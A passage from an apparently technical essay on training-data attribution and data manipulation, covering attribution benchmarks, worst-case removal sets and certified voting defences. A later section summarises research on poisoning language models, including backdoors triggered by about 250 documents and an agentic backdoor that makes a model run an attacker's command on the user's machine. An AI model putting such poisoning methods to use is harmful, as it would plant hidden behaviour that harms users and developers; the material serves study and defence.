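| 1 | 2 | 5 (5) | 5.11 (5) |

Only the third and fourth sets are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. But if we use the same scores to choose the ten most influential points, we get the second cluster, whose removal changes the target by 20.2, while removing the first cluster would change it by 100. There are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten points from 200, so almost certainly none of a few hundred random sets will contain the whole first cluster.

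Hu and colleagues therefore ask whether a higher LDS reflects a better attribution method or just a closer match to the additive assumption. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* adds that models with different interactions between examples can have identical individual scores. A test that uses only those scores cannot distinguish these models.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, consider LDS, which measures accuracy on random removals, appropriate for interpreting models and for machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. People who ask a company to delete their data are not coordinating to change the model as much as possible, so a method that predicts the effect of ordinary removals well is useful for unlearning.

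The test takes a lot of computation, since a hundred subsets with five runs each require 500 retrainings. Using too few runs makes every method look worse, because averaging over *R* runs leaves noise that divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/*R*), where λ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43 and five runs, even a perfect method would score about 0.77. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

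### Where the methods stood in 2025 and 2026

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the existing methods they tested reached about 0.25. On instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, those methods did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because MAGIC predicts the behaviour of one particular model while the others estimate an average over training runs. The table shows MAGIC's results in this and later tests.

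| Training run | Share removed at random | LDS of MAGIC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, average of ten seeds | 1%, 5% | 0.91, 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
| Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | 1%, 5% | 0.995, 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |
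| Language model with 86 million parameters, full training run | – | 0.22 and 0.17 (two seeds) | Lee and colleagues |
| Language model with 152 million parameters, four windows of 100 steps | – | 0.86 to 0.99 | Lee and colleagues |

MAGIC works well for fine-tuning and short stretches of training, but it failed on a full run that trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch. Over the run's 30,518 steps, the derivative grew so large that 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting its growth removed the overflow, but the scores were still close to chance. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines approximate methods that also follow the training path, and finds that one major source of their error depends mainly on the learning rate and the length of the path.

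Attributing many outputs is also slow, because each one needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. Chen and colleagues use fewer passes by running each one on a weighted combination of outputs, then estimating the individual scores from the results. With 100 passes for 500 test images, the better of their two methods for doing this reached an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10, half of what MAGIC achieved with one pass per image.

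*Bergson* offers a different kind of test for models too large to retrain hundreds of times. It checks whether an attribution method can find the training documents that logically imply a given fact. This helps trace where a fact came from, but a document can state a fact without having much effect on the model, for example if many other documents state it too.

### Re-scoring after each removal

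Hu and colleagues tested whether the adaptive greedy algorithm also beats one-pass ranking on a neural network. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units on 5,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The target was the log-odds of the correct digit for each of 50 test images, and the algorithms removed up to 50 training images. To reduce noise, they trained five models with the same starting values but different seeds and averaged the influence scores and removal effects across them.

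With one removal per round, the search would have needed 50 rounds for each of 50 test images on each of five models, or 12,500 retrainings. The search therefore removed five images per round. Each retraining started from the previous round's parameters, which cut it from 30 passes through the data to eight. The search also used EK-FAC to compute the scores. The experiment still took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

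The greedy algorithm had a larger average effect than one-pass ranking for every set size, and it did better on more of the test images. Hu and colleagues show the margins only in graphs. Repeating the experiment with other seeds gave the same overall result, though the share of images on which the greedy algorithm did better varied. Like the regression simulations of Kuschnig and colleagues, the experiment does not show how close either method came to the largest possible effect.

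For larger models, researchers have adjusted the scores after each choice without retraining. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for every pair of examples that measures how similarly the two affect the target. They tested it on groups of similar examples, where summed scores are least reliable, using six combinations of datasets and models up to the size of ResNet-9. The term improved the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining in all six, by as much as 0.67.

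They then used it to choose data to add. A greedy search selected 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. The search lowers a candidate's score if its effect overlaps with the effects of examples already chosen. The fine-tuned model averaged 66.9 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selecting the examples with the highest individual influence scores. The last method did worse than random selection because it kept choosing similar examples.

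Choosing data to add or keep is a different task from choosing data to remove. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, tested two greedy criteria. The first selects examples whose removal would make the model most uncertain about a prediction, and the second selects examples that are most informative about the prediction on their own. When they trained a new model on only 500 selected CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 35.3 per cent with the second criterion, 30.8 per cent with random images and 15.7 per cent with TRAK. The first criterion, designed for removals, did much worse than the second. Heo and colleagues' result with Llama is therefore only indirect evidence that re-scoring would find more damaging removals.

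### Removing the chosen set and retraining

The most direct test of a search method is to remove the set it selects, retrain the model and measure the change. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists this test, often called brittleness, as one of the three standard general-purpose evaluations, along with LDS and the correlation with single-example removals. Removing random sets of the same size gives a baseline, needed because retraining alone can change a borderline prediction. Removing sets chosen by other methods shows whether the search improves on those methods.

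Tailor and colleagues took test examples that a model classified correctly, removed the training examples each method selected, and counted how many predictions became wrong after retraining. Only training examples with the same label as the test example could be removed. Their greedy methods caused the most errors on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and on CIFAR-10, though TRAK caused nearly as many on CIFAR-10. On a language task with BERT, influence functions with EK-FAC did better for small sets, and the greedy methods matched them for larger ones. Re-scoring therefore did not always give the best results, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the methods also used different scores.

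Pan and colleagues ran the test on language models with seven and eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned slightly altered copies of a model and scored each training example by how closely its loss varied with the loss on the test examples across the copies. They mainly compared their method with LoGra, which compresses gradients much as TRAK does.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Examples removed | Result after retraining |
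|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20,000 mathematics problems | 500 to 3,000 | Accuracy fell further than with LoGra |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 instructions | 5,000 to 17,500 | LoGra was slightly ahead at 5,000 removals but well behind for larger sets |

These sets range from 2.5 to 87.5 per cent of the data. They are far larger than those in the regression audits, so we can learn little from them about whether a handful of examples could change the models' answers. On the instruction data, the difference between the two methods became significant only after at least 5,000 removals. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models trained on deliberately false facts, uses much smaller sets. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made the models repeat those false facts less often, and the drop was larger with attribution methods than with the simpler baselines.

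Lee and colleagues removed whole categories of data while a model with 152 million parameters was learning arithmetic. Each deletion removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text, and the model then made eight passes over the rest. They repeated each deletion with three seeds.

| Deleted blocks | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Basic arithmetic facts | 126 |
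| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 143.7 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliarity with the format instead of an inability to calculate.

Like a refit in regression, each of these tests gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Deleting the worked examples brought the score to zero, so no other set of 3,200 blocks could lower it further, but a much smaller set might have been enough. When a model's behaviour persists after the removal, the search may have missed the examples whose removal would change it.

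A set can beat random removal by a wide margin and still fall far short of the worst case. In the example with two clusters, removing ten random points changes the target by about 1.6 on average. Removing the set with the highest scores changes it by 20.2, more than twelve times as much, but only a fifth of the largest possible effect. An upper limit on the worst case requires a certificate, such as those from Abstract Gradient Training. If the removal effect is an average over training runs, even the lower bound is uncertain, and the analyst should report it with a standard error from runs not used in the search.

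## What the worst-case set says about deliberate data manipulation

Accidental data loss is unlikely to produce the worst case, but a manipulator will aim for it. In the Mexican microcredit trial, for example, a data manager could change the sign of the estimated effect by discarding one questionnaire as invalid. The possible damage depends on what kinds of changes the manipulator can make to the data.

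### Withholding, reweighting, altering and adding

A manipulator may be able to withhold records, change their weights, alter their contents or add new ones. We can compare these powers on the five points A to E that defeated the greedy search, where the line through the origin has slope 0.8. The slope is a weighted average of the ratios *y*/*x*, with weights *x*²:

slope = Σ x² (y/x) / Σ x².

The ratios are 5.8 for A, 1.13 for B and C, −1.2 for D and −2.2 for E. The slope is an average of these ratios, so no deletion can take it below −2.2 or above 5.8. Deleting a single point leaves it between 0.58 and 1.2. Reweighting has the same limits, but increasing one record's weight can bring the slope close to either one if that weight is unbounded.

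Adding a point with values x₀ and y₀ changes the slope to

(19.2 + x₀y₀) / (24 + x₀²).

With x₀ = 1, an outcome of −269.2 gives a slope of −10, and the manipulator can get any other slope by choosing a different outcome, whatever the existing data are. Altering the outcome of an existing point can also produce any slope, because a change of δ moves the slope by xδ/24.

Checking for plausible values limits how far one added point can move the slope. If the analyst rejects any record with *x* outside −3 to 3 or *y* outside −6 to 6, one added point can lower the slope only to 0.04. But changing B's outcome from 3.4 to −6 still flips the sign, because B then pulls the slope down instead of up.

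| Power | Slopes within reach | Fewest records to flip the sign | The same, with the range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | −2.2 to 5.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Reweighting | −2.2 to 5.8 | 1 (D, with a weight above 5) | 1 |
| Altering | Any | 1 | 1 |
| Adding | Any | 1 | 2 |

### What found sets and certificates mean for security

A set found by greedy search gives only a lower bound on the damage a manipulator could do by withholding that many records, because the manipulator may find a more damaging set. Only a certified lower bound on stability rules out a reversal with fewer records. For Martinez's regression, the certificate from Rubinstein and Hopkins rules out a reversal by anyone who withholds up to 28 observations.

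The timing of the manipulation also matters, because the certificate protects against a limited number of invented observations added before the audit, however extreme they are. Suppose someone had added 28 to Martinez's data. Deleting them would restore the honest dataset, and the certificate covers every deletion of up to 28 observations, so the honest data must give the same sign.

A slope whose sign survives the worst-case deletion could still change sign if records withheld in the past were restored, because added points can move the slope without limit. If existing records were altered, the sign would survive deleting them, but it might not survive restoring their original values.

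### How few training examples can change a large model

Much of the training text for large language models comes from the public web, where outsiders can add material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and each configuration was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

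The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

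The figure of 250 is an upper bound on the number of documents needed, like the size of a set found by greedy search. The failure with 100 documents does not prove that 100 are too few, because a different 100 might have worked. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. The study did not test whether the backdoors persist through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean text slowly weakened them.

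Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether the effects of poisoning survive clean post-training. They planted a more harmful behaviour, running an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1 per cent of the original training data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the finished 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. A weaker type of trigger worked on 20 per cent of prompts in one 4-billion-parameter model. That fell to 1.4 per cent in a single run when the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, which is still ten times the number in the 2025 study.

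Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where they biased models towards one company over a competitor. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15 per cent. The two studies planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, so it isn't safe to assume that either trend holds for much larger models.

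An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that text an outsider tries to place on a randomly sampled web page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the final dataset. They ran their simulations with one public filtering pipeline, and other developers' filters may differ.

The effect of poisoned examples also depends on the clean data they are mixed with. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. The model never did so when trained on these examples alone. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind without the name, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time. With that much clean data, about 500 poisoned examples were enough for the model to start learning the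 behaviour.

They explain this with a small ridge regression. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the behaviour, and the penalty on large coefficients favours the task. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that transfers is

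1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely their tasks match, and *a* and *c* depend on the penalty. With the values Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The formula fails to explain why very large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes work alone.

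Checking data one batch at a time can miss deliberate manipulation. A supplier's batch may look harmless when a model trains on it alone, yet create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with other data.

General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the poisoned share ε grew. This damage roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, whose exponent changed with model size and training time. A fixed number of poisoned documents would therefore do less general damage as the dataset grew, even if it could still plant a simple backdoor.

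### Guarantees from splitting the data and voting

Some defences limit the effect of any record, including an added one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on each prediction. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's contents, so adding or removing one record changes only one part and at most one vote.

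Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 31 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other labels. Adding or removing a training record can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead of 19 by two. After nine such changes "cat" still wins by 22 to 21, so no nine additions or removals can change the prediction. Altering a record counts as two changes, because its old and new versions may belong to different parts of the training data, so the guarantee covers only four alterations. The number of additions or removals covered can never exceed half the number of classifiers.

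Training each classifier on only a fraction of the data lowers accuracy. The guarantee in the table holds for at least half of the test images, counting only those the vote classifies correctly.

| Images | Training records | Classifiers | Guaranteed additions or removals | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
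| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

More classifiers raise the highest possible guarantee, but on harder tasks they disagree more and the winning class's lead shrinks. This problem is much smaller if the manipulator can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images, using labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the predictions for half the test images against 392 changed labels, with 89.0 per cent accuracy.

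The guarantee applies to one prediction at a time, so a manipulator who can make nine changes might use a different nine against each photograph. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the classifiers without poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by using overlapping parts of the training data, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) refines it by adding a second round of voting between the two leading labels.

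The same idea works for regression if the analyst fits a slope to each part and reports the median slope. If 80 of 101 slopes are positive, the median stays positive after any 29 additions or removals, however extreme. But a barely significant result gets little protection. With a *t*-statistic of 2 on the full data and normally distributed estimates, only about 58 of the 101 slopes would be positive, so the median would be guaranteed to stay positive after only about seven changes.

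Guaranteeing a large language model's prediction against 250 added documents takes at least 500 separately trained models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model above among 500 models would give each about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

Voting may still reduce the success of attacks that it can't guarantee to stop. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack on 10 per cent of the data used to train a one-billion-parameter model on which answers people prefer. Depending on the target and settings, the attack succeeded 9 to 47 per cent of the time against a single model, but at most 3 per cent of the time against a vote of 20 models. These results cover one attack, and a manipulator who knew about the vote might design a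 better one.

### Who benefits from an influence ranking

An auditor can use an influence ranking to decide which records to check first. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest looking for duplicates, unusual combinations of values and records from a common source. A high rank alone is not evidence of tampering, because every dataset has a most influential set. A low rank doesn't rule out tampering either. Similar fabricated records can mask one another, so it is worth scoring all the records from each source together.

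The same ranking would show a manipulator which records to withhold or alter. Konrad and Kuschnig acknowledge this risk and argue that transparency is the right response. A result is just as sensitive whether or not anyone measures its sensitivity, and measuring it lets others see and report the weakness. Secrecy would also achieve little, because stepwise deletion has been in textbooks since 1980 and one-pass ranking takes a few lines of code.

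Souly and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their poisoning results, though they withheld their code and data. They argue that publication should help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

This argument is weaker for withheld records, because an insider can rank the full dataset before deciding what to exclude, while an auditor sees only the records that remain. Openness also depends on an outsider having access to the data and a reason to audit it. With confidential medical or tax records, the only people who can compute the ranking may be those who could misuse it.

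These objections are a reason to control exclusions rather than hide the methods. Researchers can set the exclusion rules before they see any outcomes, and they can keep every excluded record with the reason for excluding it. An auditor can then put those records back and refit the model.
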